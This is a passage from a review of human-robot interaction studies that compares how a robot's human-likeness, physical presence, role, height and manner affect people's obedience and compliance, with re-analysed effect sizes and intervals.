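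The Nao's humanlike looks may also have made it harder to refuse at first but more disappointing later, and these effects may have partly cancelled out. Cadets who had worked with the Nao commented afterwards that they had expected better, more intelligent feedback from it. Those who had worked with the Roomba made this complaint much less often.

None of these robots looks much like a person, and compliance rose sharply only when a person gave the orders. Compliance might stay flat across the lower half of the ABOT scale and rise steeply near the top. Haring and colleagues suggest trying an android such as Geminoid. That would be a better test than another comparison between a robot and a person, because a person differs from a Nao in more than looks. Participants know that a person can take offence, think less of them or tell a supervisor.

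### Pepper as a supervisor and as Milgram's experimenter

Researchers at SWPS University in Poland repeated the file-renaming task with the wheeled humanoid Pepper. In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) report that 63 per cent of participants obeyed Pepper and 75 per cent obeyed a person. This gap of 12 percentage points is much smaller than the 40-point gap in Manitoba. Pepper's appearance probably doesn't explain the difference, since its ABOT score is slightly below the Nao's. The participants came from another country and took part about a decade later, and the Polish researchers may have applied the prods differently. According to SWPS University, Pepper or the experimenter stepped in when participants seemed reluctant or paused for more than ten seconds, so people could be prodded without asking to stop.

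People also did less work for Pepper, renaming an average of 224 files compared with 355 for the human supervisor. The university reports that each file took an average of 82 seconds under the robot and 23 under the person, but the totals are the safer measure because these times are hard to reconcile with them. At 82 seconds each, 224 files would take about five hours. The times may be averages of each participant's own average, which a few people who hardly worked would push up.

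In Haring's experiments, by contrast, people who stayed on for a robot worked as carefully as those who stayed on for a person. Participants who expected a test had a reason to pay attention, whereas those renaming files for Pepper could comply by staying in the chair and working slowly. Counting only the people who stay to the end would miss resistance in the form of slow work.

SWPS University presents the findings alongside the general claims that a robot's humanlike features affect trust and obedience, and that people see more humanlike robots as more competent and trustworthy. The experiment can't support the claim about obedience, because its participants worked under either Pepper or a person, and none worked under a machine-like robot. Such a robot might also have got 63 per cent obedience. Higher ratings for competence or trust wouldn't show that a humanlike appearance affects obedience.

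The same limitation applies to an earlier experiment by Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), reported in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, in which either a professor or a humanoid robot told participants to give electric shocks to someone in the next room. The experiment used the ten-switch version of Milgram's procedure, which ends at 150 volts, and the shocks were again fake. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, 18 of the 20 people in each group pressed all ten switches. The two who refused the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth switches, and the two who refused the robot both stopped at the eighth.

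Unlike extra practice or tedious clerical work, this task involved doing something people might think was wrong, so it comes closer to obedience in the strict sense. People obeyed the robot as often as the professor. With only 20 people in each group, though, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 20 percentage points in the robot's favour to about 20 in the professor's. A gap as large as the one in Manitoba is therefore unlikely, but a gap of 12 points, which Maj and colleagues later found, is still possible.

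Grzyb and Dolinski's testing group, which had a human experimenter, also reached 90 per cent. If nearly everyone finishes whoever is in charge, the situation may account for most of the obedience, and comparing two authorities is unlikely to reveal a difference between them. A machine-like robot might have produced the same rate.

### Whether participants were obeying the absent experimenter

Participants in these studies may have kept working because they thought the researchers wanted them to, and treated the robot as a messenger. The Nao couldn't cut their pay, and they knew that a university had put it there. Cormier and his co-authors raise this possibility themselves in a passage that IEEE Spectrum quotes, writing that participants may have deflected the authority role "from the robot to a person".

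Participants in the Manitoba study might have obeyed the robot as a favour to the engineers, because the researchers had told them that they were helping the engineering department test a new robot with advanced artificial intelligence. This could also explain why some participants carried on despite thinking that the robot was broken. They had little reason to obey a malfunctioning machine, but the researchers would still want their data.

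Other behaviour fits this explanation less well. Many participants negotiated with the Nao, which would have been pointless if they thought it only relayed someone else's decision. Some people in the radar experiments talked back to the robot in strong language, which Haring and colleagues take as a sign that they didn't know the experimenter was watching through a webcam. If they thought they were alone, they probably weren't trying to impress whoever was behind the robot, but they might still have believed that the experimenter expected them to follow the coach's instructions.

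The Manitoba experiment with a remote-controlled robot comes closest to directly testing the objection that people were obeying a human behind the machine. If they were, they should have obeyed more when the robot was plainly under a human's control than when it seemed autonomous. Geiskkovitch and colleagues found no such effect. This is some evidence against the objection, but the groups were small, and participants may have assumed that a researcher was in charge in both cases.

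The absent experimenter can't fully explain the large differences between the human and robot conditions in Manitoba and in the radar experiments. The university backed the actor as much as the Nao, yet the actor got nearly twice as many people to finish, so it mattered who delivered the prods. But the objection does cast doubt on the other half of the finding, that a robot can make 46 per cent of people finish a tedious task or get them to practise for ten more minutes. To support that claim, researchers need to know what people would do without a robot.

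Haring's experiments had no such baseline. If the computer had displayed the four prods as text and people had practised for another eight minutes on average, the robots themselves would account for about two of the ten minutes. Haring and colleagues propose two conditions that would help, one with a voice but no visible coach and one with no coach. They note that the experimenter would probably still exert some pressure in these conditions.

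They also doubt that participants fully accepted the authority the experimenter had given the coaches. The experimenter had introduced the coaches as help with a difficult task, but several participants complained that the feedback didn't help them learn. If participants thought the robots were poor coaches, they had less reason to obey them. The human coaches used the same kind of script, but participants may have judged them less harshly out of politeness.

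The objection also applies to the robot's shape. If people were obeying the university, replacing a Nao with a disc or a server only changed what delivered the orders, and there was little reason to expect the body to matter. The similar results for different robots could therefore mean that shape has no influence, or that the robots had little authority of their own for shape to strengthen or weaken. Chang's *Authoritative Robots* offers a proof of concept that a robot can create an authoritative presence through its own behaviour. Giving that behaviour to a humanoid and to a machine-like robot, without an experimenter endorsing either, would separate the two explanations. The existing experiments are closer to the situation of a robot that an employer has openly put in charge, because that robot's authority would also come from someone else.

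## The same robot in the room and on a screen

Civilians in the radar experiment worked about four minutes longer when their coach was beside them than when it appeared on a monitor, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Haring and colleagues based this comparison on an earlier Yale experiment, in which physical presence made a clearer difference, but only when the robot asked for something odd.

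### Moving books and throwing them away

Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues (2008), in *The effect of presence on human-robot interaction*, had volunteers work with a humanoid robot on simple tasks that involved moving books. Some volunteers shared a room with the robot, and others saw it over a live video feed, so it could still respond to what they did. The tasks tested whether people greeted the robot and cooperated with it, how far they trusted it and how much personal space they gave it.

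The test of trust was whether people would throw books away when the robot asked. People readily greeted the robot and moved books for it whether it was in the room or on a screen, but those who had it in the room were more likely to throw the books away. They also kept a greater distance from it, though they may just have been wary of its moving arm, which couldn't hit the people watching on a screen.

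The ordinary requests had little chance of revealing an effect of presence. Hardly anyone has a reason to refuse to move a book, so almost everyone does it wherever the robot is. Suppose that people comply when the pressure they feel exceeds their reluctance, that reluctance follows a bell curve, and that a robot in the room adds pressure equal to half the typical spread in reluctance (d = 0.5). The numbers below are invented, but they show how much depends on the request:

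- If 97.7 per cent of people would move a book for the robot on the screen, the added pressure raises compliance to 99.4 per cent. Researchers would need nearly 800 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.
- If 50 per cent would throw a book away for the robot on the screen, the same added pressure raises compliance to 69 per cent. About 100 people in each group would be enough.

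Presence would also seem irrelevant if a robot asked people to set fire to the books, because nearly everyone would refuse.

Unclear gestures don't explain why people were less likely to carry out the unusual request for the robot on a screen. A flat picture doesn't show exactly where in the room an arm is pointing, so some people may have left the books alone because they weren't sure the robot meant the bin. But a fuller version of the experiment, published in 2011, included a video robot whose gestures came with extra three-dimensional information to make them clear, and people were still less likely to carry out the request for it than for the robot in the room.

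Deference to the absent experimenter doesn't easily explain the difference either, because the robot had the university's backing both in the room and on the screen. But people may have doubted that a robot on a screen knew what it was asking for. A robot beside the books appears to see them, while one in another room might have mistaken somebody's textbooks for rubbish. In that case, presence would have made the robot seem better informed without making it harder to defy. Asking participants what they thought the robot could see would help distinguish these explanations.

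### Health advice from a nurse robot

Powers, Kiesler and colleagues (2007) found, in *Comparing a Computer Agent with a Humanoid Robot*, that a robot's presence had different effects on what people did, what they remembered and how much they liked the robot. In the experiment, 113 people discussed their health habits with Pearl, a nurse robot about 135 centimetres tall, or with an animated character modelled on it. Pearl was either in the room or projected live from another room, at life size, onto a large screen. The animated character appeared on the same screen or on a computer monitor.

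The robot or character spoke aloud, and participants typed their answers. It asked about exercise, diet and flossing, and it asked embarrassing questions, such as whether they had ever deliberately said something to hurt someone's feelings. After 10 to 15 minutes, participants filled in a survey beside a bowl of chocolate bars and health bars, which the experimenter invited them to eat. The researchers later counted the bars that were left.

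| Measure | Character on monitor | Character projected | Robot projected | Robot in the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19 | 19 | 38 | 37 |
| Minutes of conversation | 12.6 | 13.0 | 13.8 | 13.7 |
| Words about their own bad behaviour | 28.6 | 22.6 | 16.3 | 15.7 |
| Tips recalled (one average for both characters) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Rating for trustworthiness | 3.64 | 3.89 | 4.04 | 4.33 |
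| Rating for responsiveness | 4.12 | 4.08 | 4.37 | 4.91 |
| Rating for respectfulness | 5.12 | 5.04 | 5.22 | 5.77 |
| Rating for dominance | 4.37 | 4.35 | 4.57 | 4.59 |

The evidence that presence made people follow the advice is weak. People who had the robot in the room expressed somewhat stronger intentions to exercise, floss and eat salads than those who saw it projected, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08). People also don't always act on their intentions, and when participants could act on the advice a few minutes later, the four groups didn't differ in the calories they ate from the bowl.

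People were less cooperative with the robots in one respect, writing fewer words about their own bad behaviour to either robot than to the animated characters, even though the questions were the same. Powers and colleagues attribute this to worry about being judged. If a physical robot makes people feel judged, they may go along with its requests more readily but be less willing to tell it anything embarrassing. A hospital might therefore get more honest answers about drinking by using an animated character on a monitor.

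Presence had much clearer effects on people's opinions. They found the conversation more helpful and enjoyable with the robot in the room than with the projected one, and rated its personality more favourably. Its advantage over the projected robot had a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 1.0 points for both responsiveness and respectfulness. For dominance, the difference was only 0.02 points, with an interval from about −0.4 to 0.5. These ratings don't fit well with the idea that a robot in the room gets its way by pressuring people, since participants found it more courteous and attentive but hardly any more domineering. But Pearl was giving health tips, and a robot enforcing orders might come across differently.

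Participants also remembered less of what the robot in the room told them. They recalled fewer of the ways it listed to keep the mind active, such as crosswords and chess, than people who had seen the projected robot or an animated character. The groups did equally well on multiple-choice questions, so participants had retained some of the information. A few participants, especially in the group with the robot in the room, had trouble understanding its synthetic speech. The researchers adjusted for this in their analysis and suspect that the robot was distracting. Even if a robot holds people's attention, it may have less influence the next day because they have forgotten its advice.

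Wright (2021), in *Anthropomorphic interactions with a robot and robot-like agent*, summarises another account that the same team published in 2008. The four set-ups and the instructions to participants match those of 2007, so the two accounts probably describe the same experiment. Wright writes that the physical robot won "hands-down" on interaction. In the 2007 figures, people talked to the robots for about a minute longer than to the characters, but they talked no longer to the robot in the room than to the robot on a screen.

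Other researchers cite the 2008 account as showing that people were more likely to choose a healthy snack when the advice came from the robot in the room. This result and the 2007 finding on calories could both be true, although they seem to conflict, because someone who chooses a health bar can eat two. Still, an effect found on one measure of snacking but not on another is weak evidence that a robot's presence changes what people eat.

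### Being liked and being followed

People may like a physical robot more than an on-screen one but follow it less. Powers and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Yamato and colleagues in which a small rabbit robot or an animated rabbit recommended names for colours. Participants felt closer to the robot, but the animated rabbit had more influence on the names they chose. The result may not carry over to orders, because both rabbits gave advice on a matter of taste, which participants could take or refuse without losing anything or offending anyone.

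Li surveyed 33 experimental works and found that robots were more persuasive, and viewed more favourably, when they were in the room than when they appeared on video or were replaced by an animated counterpart. People also performed better on tasks with a robot in the room than with one on video. These findings suggest that a robot's presence affects how people behave as well as how much they like it, although persuasion can include changes of opinion that people don't act on.

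Li assessed the direction of each study's effects, which indicates how consistently presence helped but not by how much. A pooled effect size would show whether presence adds two percentage points to compliance or twenty. Published studies may also overstate the benefit of presence, because researchers find it easier to publish a difference than a failure to find one.

Reviews also tend to combine outcomes that have different implications for control. *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots*, which covers 65 studies published from 2003 to 2017, starts from the hypothesis that a body measurably affects both the performance and the perception of social interactions. A robot that people enjoy more but obey no more would satisfy half of that hypothesis. In its opening summary of earlier work, the review lists greater engagement and enjoyment as effects of physical embodiment, but neither is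 a measure of compliance.

A robot's physical presence seems to improve people's opinions of it even when it doesn't look human. In the experiments in *Politeness in Human–Robot Interaction*, which used non-humanoid robots, people reported more enjoyment and trust with a live robot than with one on video. This fits the view that presence and human-likeness have separate effects, but people who report trusting a robot may not do what it says.

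*The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains* comes closer to testing behaviour. Its 100 participants solved puzzles under one of five conditions. Three groups received personalised advice from the same tutor, as a voice, on video or as a robot in the room. A fourth group got random advice from a robot, and the fifth got no advice. The robot's physical presence increased learning. The design is unusually useful because comparing the voice and video groups shows what the robot's image adds. But people can learn more from a tutor by concentrating harder, without feeling more need to obey it.

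None of this establishes that a robot is harder to overrule when it is physically present. Researchers have studied that question separately by comparing physical and simulated robots that plead not to be switched off, and by comparing a robot with a computer as the adviser in a hospital task.

### What else changes on a screen

Moving a robot to a screen often changes how large it looks, how far it is from the person and where it seems to be looking. Size matters because a robot beside a desk may be many times larger than its picture on a laptop, and Powers and colleagues mention evidence from video calls that people have more social impact when the picture makes them look taller.

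Their own measurements make it possible to check whether size explains why people preferred Pearl to the animated character. How large a face looks depends on its width and its distance, and the angle it fills is 2 × arctan(width / (2 × distance)):

- Robot in the room: 8 inches wide at 44 inches, or 10.4 degrees.
- Robot projected: 8 inches wide at 50 inches, or 9.1 degrees.
- Character on the monitor: 4.5 inches wide at 21 inches, or 12.2 degrees.
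- Character projected: 13 inches wide at 50 inches, or 14.8 degrees.

The animated character's face looked larger on both screens than the robot's did, but people still preferred the robot, so face size can't explain the preference. However, the robot in the room was visible in full, while the projection cut off the bottom of its body. Distance doesn't seem to explain much either, because the projected robot was only six inches farther away than the real one, and people talked to the animated character for about as long on the nearby monitor as on the distant screen.

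Eye contact is harder to equalise. A face looking straight out of a flat picture seems to look at everyone in the room, while a physical robot can look at one person and then turn to the books. Height also affects eye contact, and *Effect of a Robot on User Perceptions* adjusted the chairs to keep the robot at eye level.

Novelty could also inflate the effect of presence. Someone who has never met a robot might throw a book away out of curiosity about what the robot will do next. Repeating the comparison with people who have worked beside the robot for several weeks would show how much of the effect lasts.

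The animated character in the health study had a further disadvantage, because the experimenter told everyone that they would be talking to "this robot". Wright reports that some people were disappointed to find a software character, which they didn't consider a real robot. Their disappointment may explain some of the robot's lead in the ratings.

A robot on live video still has a body somewhere, so the Yale experiment compared a nearby body with a distant one and can't show what happens when there is no body at all. Li's finding that people respond alike to robots and virtual characters on a screen suggests that a distant body matters little. Some individual results suggest that it matters more. In the health study, people spent as long with the projected robot as with the one in the room and told both equally little about their bad behaviour. *Effect of a Robot on User Perceptions* likewise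 found similar reactions to a robot that wasn't in the room. Knowing that a real machine is listening somewhere may be enough to make people guarded, even if they would throw away a book at its request only when it was beside them.

Researchers also cannot correct video results by a fixed amount, because studies disagree about whether a screen weakens or strengthens effects. The researchers who ran the politeness experiments suggested that video studies may show somewhat weaker effects than live ones. *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) found the reverse for how far people attribute a mind to a robot. Describing the robot differently and changing its social behaviour both had significant effects in virtual experiments, but neither did in a real-world setting. The researchers tentatively suggest that people see only part of the interaction in a virtual encounter, so any change the experimenter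 makes stands out more. A survey in which people watch clips of robots giving orders could therefore overstate the importance of a robot's manner and understate the effect of its presence.

### The same words from a body, a screen or a speaker

When a robot talks using a language model, researchers can run the same software in a body, on a screen and through a loudspeaker. The comparison is still hard to control, because the model adapts its replies to what a person says. If people argue more with the robot in the room, they will also hear more arguments from it, so the groups will differ in what they heard as well as in where the robot was. Researchers could fix the wording of the request and let the model generate its own wording only in the conversation before it.

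They would also need a measure of behaviour, such as the one in the refrigerator experiment in *Relational Appliances* (2026), which recorded whether people complied with a robot's snack recommendations. In a laboratory furnished as an apartment, participants fetched snacks during simulated commercial breaks from a refrigerator with a human-sized robotic head inside. The head recommended healthy snacks to a randomly chosen group and only chatted with the rest. Since both groups met the head, the comparison tests the effect of the health advice and not of the body. A third group that heard the same advice from a speaker on the refrigerator door would test the effect of the body.

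*A Matter of Height* (2025), which compared a short robot with a tall one, used a request that would suit a test of presence even better. Participants finished a computer task and heard that the experiment was over. While they waited for their credits, a robot brought in a tablet inviting them to fill out a 300-question questionnaire, and the researchers recorded how many questions each person agreed to answer. That number is a finer measure than a yes or no, and people who think the experiment has ended have less reason to go along for the experimenter's sake. Showing the same invitation on a wall screen, with the robot on live video beside it, would test whether people find it easier to say no when the robot isn't in the room.

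## Whether role, size and manner outweigh human shape

*Whose Job Is It Anyway?* (Hinds, Roberts and Jones, 2004) compared the effects of a robot's job and its looks in one experiment, which varied whether the robot was called a supervisor and whether it had a face. Neither change had a detectable effect on how far people relied on the robot, though both affected what people thought about the work afterwards.

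### A supervisor, a peer and a subordinate

The researchers asked 292 students to collect parts for remote-control devices with a partner called Chip. Each student read out a list of parts, and Chip named the drawer that held each one and carried the bins on a tray. Depending on the group, Chip was a man, a robot with a humanlike covering or the same robot with a machine-like covering. Written instructions described Chip as the student's supervisor, peer or subordinate. Each of the nine combinations of partner and rank had 32 or 33 students, so the researchers could measure the effects of looks and rank separately and check whether the effect of one depended on the other.

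The same man played the human Chip and, from the next room, controlled and spoke for both versions of the robot. He used one script and didn't know which rank each student had read about. The humanlike covering gave the robot a face, hair, a denim shirt and a baseball cap, while the machine-like covering made it an angular silver box.

The researchers planted five problems in the task, such as a drawer with too few connectors of the right colour. They scored reliance from video, marking students down for not consulting Chip when Chip had better information. Afterwards the students rated how responsible they had felt for the task and how much credit and blame Chip deserved. The table's rank columns average the results for the two robots and leave out those for the man.

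| Measure | Man | Humanlike robot | Machine-like robot | Robot supervisor | Robot peer | Robot subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on Chip (1–5) | 4.73 | 4.60 | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.60 | 4.51 |
| Own responsibility (1–7) | 4.81 | 4.64 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| Credit to Chip (1–7) | 4.54 | 4.50 | 4.13 | 4.08 | 4.39 | 4.47 |
| Blame for Chip (1–7) | 3.27 | 3.39 | 3.30 | 3.83 | 3.07 | 3.13 |

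Students relied on the man slightly more than on the robots (p = 0.03). They relied on the humanlike robot only 0.18 points more than on the machine-like one (95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.4), and slightly less on robot supervisors than on the other robots. Both differences between robots could be due to chance. But reliance averaged 4.58 out of 5 across the experiment, which left little room for a more human appearance or a supervisor's title to raise it.

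The humanlike covering made students feel 0.38 points less responsible for the task (d ≈ 0.4), and they gave the humanlike robot more of the credit. Students whose partner was a machine-like subordinate felt most responsible (5.24). Hinds and colleagues therefore suggest machine-like robots for jobs where the robot is likely to make mistakes, since people who feel responsible may check more carefully. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment didn't test whether students with the humanlike robot let more errors through, and feeling responsible was almost uncorrelated with reliance (−0.06).

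When the robot was called a supervisor, students mainly blamed it more and credited it less. The researchers compare this to the *Dilbert* comic strip, in which everyone knows the boss is useless. Their task gave the robot no chance to show special skill as a supervisor, so one that plainly knew more than the student might have fared better.

The two coverings also differed less in human-likeness than their descriptions suggest. In a pilot study, 94 people at a plaza on the Stanford campus each met one version of the robot and rated its human-likeness from 1 to 7. The humanlike version, in its denim shirt, averaged 3.69, which is below the midpoint of 4, and the machine-like version averaged 2.90. Both versions spoke with a real man's voice, which may have made the silver box seem more human than it looked.

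### A robot guard at the exit

The students in that experiment and the people who renamed files or practised on radar images had all agreed to take part. Agrawal and Williams (2017), in *Robot authority and human obedience*, instead put a robot guard in a publicly accessible building and observed whoever came along. These passers-by hadn't agreed to cooperate, so they had less reason to obey for an experimenter's sake.

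The robot was a PR2, a large research machine with two arms and a torso that can rise. On two Sunday afternoons it stood in front of an exit, with enough room for people to walk around it, and told them to use another door 30 metres away. In a preliminary version of the experiment, the PR2 held a sign saying that the exit was closed, and 29 of 37 people (78 per cent) went to the other door. In the main version it had no sign. If people kept coming, it spread its arms and rose to its full height, moving faster if they approached faster. In that version, 29 of 48 people (60 per cent) complied.

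People rated the PR2 as more aggressive with the gestures than with the sign (2.35 against 1.73 out of 5). Its threatening manner clearly didn't increase compliance much, and may have reduced it. The 95% interval runs from 37 percentage points fewer people complying to one point more. The missing sign could also explain a reduction, since people might infer from a written notice that the building's managers had closed the door, but think that a robot waving its arms was malfunctioning.

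McClurg and Wagner list Agrawal and Williams's study under the effects of a robot's embodiment, as showing that people complied more often when they perceived the guard as more humanlike. In the study, people who disobeyed did see the robot as less humanlike, but the difference was small. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 2.74 among the 25 people who obeyed and answered the questionnaire, and 2.55 among the 18 who disobeyed and answered it. The 95% interval for this 0.19 gap runs from about −0.5 to 0.9, so chance could easily have produced it.

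Even a large gap wouldn't show that a humanlike appearance makes people comply. Everyone in the main version met the same PR2, so its appearance can't explain why some people obeyed and others didn't. How humanlike a robot seems depends as much on the person as on the robot. Someone who sees a machine as humanlike may feel ruder ignoring it, which is the explanation the citation implies. But people rated the robot after deciding what to do, and someone who had just walked around it may have called it a mere machine to justify doing so. People who like technology could also be more likely both to obey the robot and to rate it as humanlike.

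Ratings like these can't replace an experiment that changes a robot's appearance, such as the one by Hinds and colleagues, because impressions of human-likeness shift for reasons unrelated to the robot's body.

### Authority that persuades and authority that doesn't

A robot's role can affect how people see it. In Saunderson and Nejat's *Persuasive robots should avoid authority* (2021), a Pepper robot acted as either a peer or an authority figure, with the same body in both roles. Participants called the authoritative Pepper "inhuman" and "creepy", according to Cosmos' *Beware the robot bearing gifts*.

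The participants, 32 volunteers, worked on difficult attention and memory tasks. After each person gave an answer, Pepper suggested a different one, and the researchers measured how far the person's second answer moved towards it. Pepper was more persuasive as a peer than as an authority. This is the opposite of what the researchers had expected from studies of people, as Saunderson explains in Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*

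Saunderson and Nejat offer possible reasons. People may not have accepted the robot as a legitimate authority, they may have found its behaviour domineering, or they may have felt it threatened their freedom to decide, as reactance theory predicts. The University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures* adds that men may be more defiant towards authority figures than women. These explanations would call for different remedies. An employer could make a robot's authority more legitimate by explaining who appointed it and why, but that might increase resistance if people resent being told what to do.

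Pepper also controlled money, and it persuaded people more when it offered rewards than when it threatened penalties. The researchers explain this with prospect theory, which holds that people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and take risks when they stand to lose. If participants thought Pepper's suggestion was safer than their own estimate, they would accept it to secure a reward but keep their estimate to avoid a penalty. If this explanation is right, a friendlier manner wouldn't have removed the difference.

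Other experiments found that authority helped. McClurg and Wagner report that participants in a study by Sembroski and colleagues were more likely to comply with a robot when they perceived it as having more authority than the experimenter. In Hou's mixed teams, people followed whichever partner had authority, human or robot. These results may differ from Saunderson and Nejat's because authority matters most when people have to choose between two sources of instructions. Saunderson and Nejat's volunteers were weighing Pepper's suggestion against their own judgement, and a title gives people little reason to think their memory is wrong. This explanation is speculative, since the studies also differed in their robots and tasks.

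A role can also influence people without giving the robot any authority. In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) placed a robot outside a locked student dormitory, where it asked passers-by to let it in. Only 3 of 16 people who were alone did. When the robot posed as a food-delivery agent for an invented company, Robot Grub, 16 of 21 did. The delivery job explains why the robot is at the door and suggests that someone inside is waiting for food.

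Even without the delivery story, groups let the robot in 10 times out of 14. Booth and colleagues also found that, among people who identified the robot as a bomb threat, 7 of 8 individuals and 6 of 7 groups still helped it. The samples are small, but they suggest that people don't need to accept a robot's authority, or even trust it, before they do what it asks.

### Conversation, pauses and movement

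Researchers have also tried to create authority through a robot's manner alone. For *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots*, Chang, Rea and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 researchers about how they stop participants in Wizard of Oz studies from suspecting a hidden operator. They then made a Pepper robot do the opposite. It held open-ended conversations, paused for between half a second and five seconds before replying, moved at an uneven speed and commented on things behind it. They thought people might defer to a robot that seemed unusually capable or seemed to have a human operator.

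In an online experiment, 942 people in Taiwan watched videos of either this less predictable Pepper or a more conventional one guiding a museum visitor. They imagined themselves as the visitor and said whether they would carry out four requests, such as walking the robot to its charger. People agreed to an average of 3.53 requests from the less predictable Pepper and 3.42 from the conventional one (d ≈ 0.13). But they rated the less predictable Pepper as having less authority, so authority can't explain the extra agreement.

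These answers are probably weak evidence of how people would behave. One request was to donate 1,000 yen to robot research, and at least 96 per cent of people in each group agreed, a rate few museums could expect from real visitors. Those who agreed only had to watch a 30-second video of an actor handing over the money, compared with four seconds for a refusal.

### A short table and a tall one

Size is easier to vary on its own than manner, at least on a robot built from stackable modules. *A Matter of Height* used a wheeled service table with no face or voice to bring people a 300-question survey on a tablet. Adding one module raised the table from 95 to 132 centimetres and changed nothing else. Twenty-two students saw the short version and 22 saw the tall one. Everyone sat in an armchair, so the tall table probably reached or passed their eye level.

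About as many students picked up the tablet from the short robot (17 of 22) as from the tall one (15 of 22). They could stop after every 25 questions. Those with the short robot answered 132.9 on average, compared with 80.6 for those with the tall one. Among humans, by contrast, taller people tend to have more authority and be more persuasive.

The difference of 52 questions is large but very uncertain. After adjusting for each student's height and age, the researchers report p = 0.05 and treat the result as significant. Their test statistic, F(1, 40) = 4.00, gives a p-value of about 0.052, and the 95% interval runs from about zero to 105 questions. A few students with plenty of free time could have changed the averages considerably.

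The tall robot also made people more uncomfortable, with a discomfort rating of 2.74 out of 9 compared with 1.87 for the short one. Students more often described the short robot as cute or nice. None of them gave the robot's height as a reason for answering or stopping, and they instead mentioned wanting to help, being curious or having an exam to study for. Discomfort is still a plausible explanation, because people often don't know what influenced them. Convenience is less likely, since the students held the tablet themselves and the robot backed away while they used it.

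Earlier research on height is mixed. *A Matter of Height* describes a study by Rae and colleagues in which people spoke to someone through a telepresence robot, a screen on wheels that shows a remote person's face. When the robot was shorter than the participant, the remote person had less authority. A taller machine may therefore help when a human is speaking through it but make people uneasy when it acts on its own. Chang and colleagues also cite research in which making a robot taller didn't necessarily make it seem more authoritative. This fits the cadets' results with Baxter, which was the tallest robot coach but got the least extra practice time.

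### A robot boss with a face

A humanlike appearance might matter more when a robot does something unpleasant. Yam, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *When your boss is a robot*, had a robot supervisor criticise students at a university in Asia and then gave them a chance to retaliate. The robot had the same body for every student. For half of them, it had an animated face, spoke with an American accent and introduced itself as Paul. For the rest, it had a blank screen and a mechanical voice, and called itself Robot 17,541.

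In the first experiment, 179 students took a quiz on obscure football facts and then played a passing game. Both tasks were too ambiguous for the students to judge how well they had done. The robot told each student, in front of another student who was secretly working with the researchers, that they had done very badly and were dragging the team down. Afterwards the students could turn a dial from one to seven to divert power from the robot. According to the instructions, the robot would be "happiest" at full capacity, and the highest setting would put it into something like a coma. A second experiment, with 164 students, was the same except that the robot criticised the other student while the participant watched.

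The paper's subtitle is "Workers are more spiteful to robot supervisors that seem more human". But the students who got Paul didn't turn the dial noticeably further than those who got Robot 17,541. The correlation between the version of the robot and the dial setting was 0.01 in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second. With two groups of about equal size, the difference between their averages is twice the correlation times the typical spread, which was 1.72 steps in both experiments:

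- Criticised students: 2 × 0.01 × 1.72 ≈ 0.03 steps further for Paul.
- Watching students: 2 × 0.07 × 1.72 ≈ 0.24 steps further for Paul.

Pooling the two gives about 0.13 steps, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 steps less to 0.5 steps more on the seven-step dial.

Yam and colleagues base their claim on a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a chain of smaller ones. Students rated Paul higher for agency, meaning the ability to think, plan and act. Those who rated agency higher also tended to see the criticism as more abusive, and those who saw more abuse tended to turn the dial further. Multiplying these links gives an indirect effect that is statistically significant in both experiments but is only 0.08 steps in the first and 0.04 in the second.

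Only the first link in this chain was tested by random assignment. The others are correlations between people's impressions and their behaviour, and they have the same weakness as the PR2 ratings. A student who felt insulted may have called the robot abusive and turned the dial for that reason, regardless of the robot's face. Other students may have turned the dial to save electricity, since the instructions also mentioned that the robot used a lot.

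The experiments therefore support the claim that giving a robot a face, a name and a human voice makes people credit it with slightly more agency. They don't show that it leads more people to act against the robot. The two versions of the robot also differed only mildly in how humanlike they seemed. When 200 people online watched one version or the other, their average ratings differed by only 0.37 standard deviations.

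In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Yam argues that the effect of human-likeness depends on what the robot is doing. People see robots that can criticise or replace them as threats and robots that serve them as friends. In a service setting, people who saw a robot as more humanlike were more forgiving of its errors. This would explain why human-likeness has no consistent effect across studies, but the dial results are too weak to establish that it makes people more hostile to robots they find threatening.

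### How the changes compare

The table gives d for six of these comparisons. A positive d means that people went along with the robot more. For yes-or-no outcomes, d is √3/π (about 0.55) times the natural logarithm of the odds ratio. At the dormitory, the odds of a person letting the robot in were 16 to 5 with the delivery story and 3 to 13 without it. The odds ratio is 13.9, so d = 0.55 × ln(13.9) ≈ 1.5.

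| What the researchers changed | d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlike covering in place of a machine-like one (Hinds and colleagues) | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.5 |
| Face, name and human voice added to a critical robot (Yam and colleagues) | −0.1 | −0.3 to 0.1 |
| Title of supervisor in place of peer or subordinate (Hinds and colleagues) | −0.2 | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Threatening gestures in place of a sign (the PR2 guard) | −0.5 | −1.0 to 0.1 |
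| Taller body (*A Matter of Height*) | −0.6 | −1.2 to 0.0 |
| Delivery job in place of no stated job (Booth and colleagues) | 1.5 | 0.6 to 2.3 |

Giving the robot a delivery job is the only change that had a clear effect, and that effect is larger than any plausible effect of either change to human-likeness. This supports the view that role and conduct matter more than human shape, but only when the role gives people a reason to help. A title alone did not help the robot in the parts depot, and acting as an authority made Pepper less persuasive. A manager who wants staff to follow a robot's instructions would probably gain more by explaining what the robot is for than by calling it a supervisor.

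The comparison is limited because opening a door, consulting a partner and turning down a dial are different acts. Only Hinds and colleagues varied rank and looks in the same task, and the intervals for the two effects overlap, so their experiment can't show that one outweighs the other. The humanlike versions were also only modestly more humanlike than the alternatives, and a robot that people could mistake for a person might have a larger effect.

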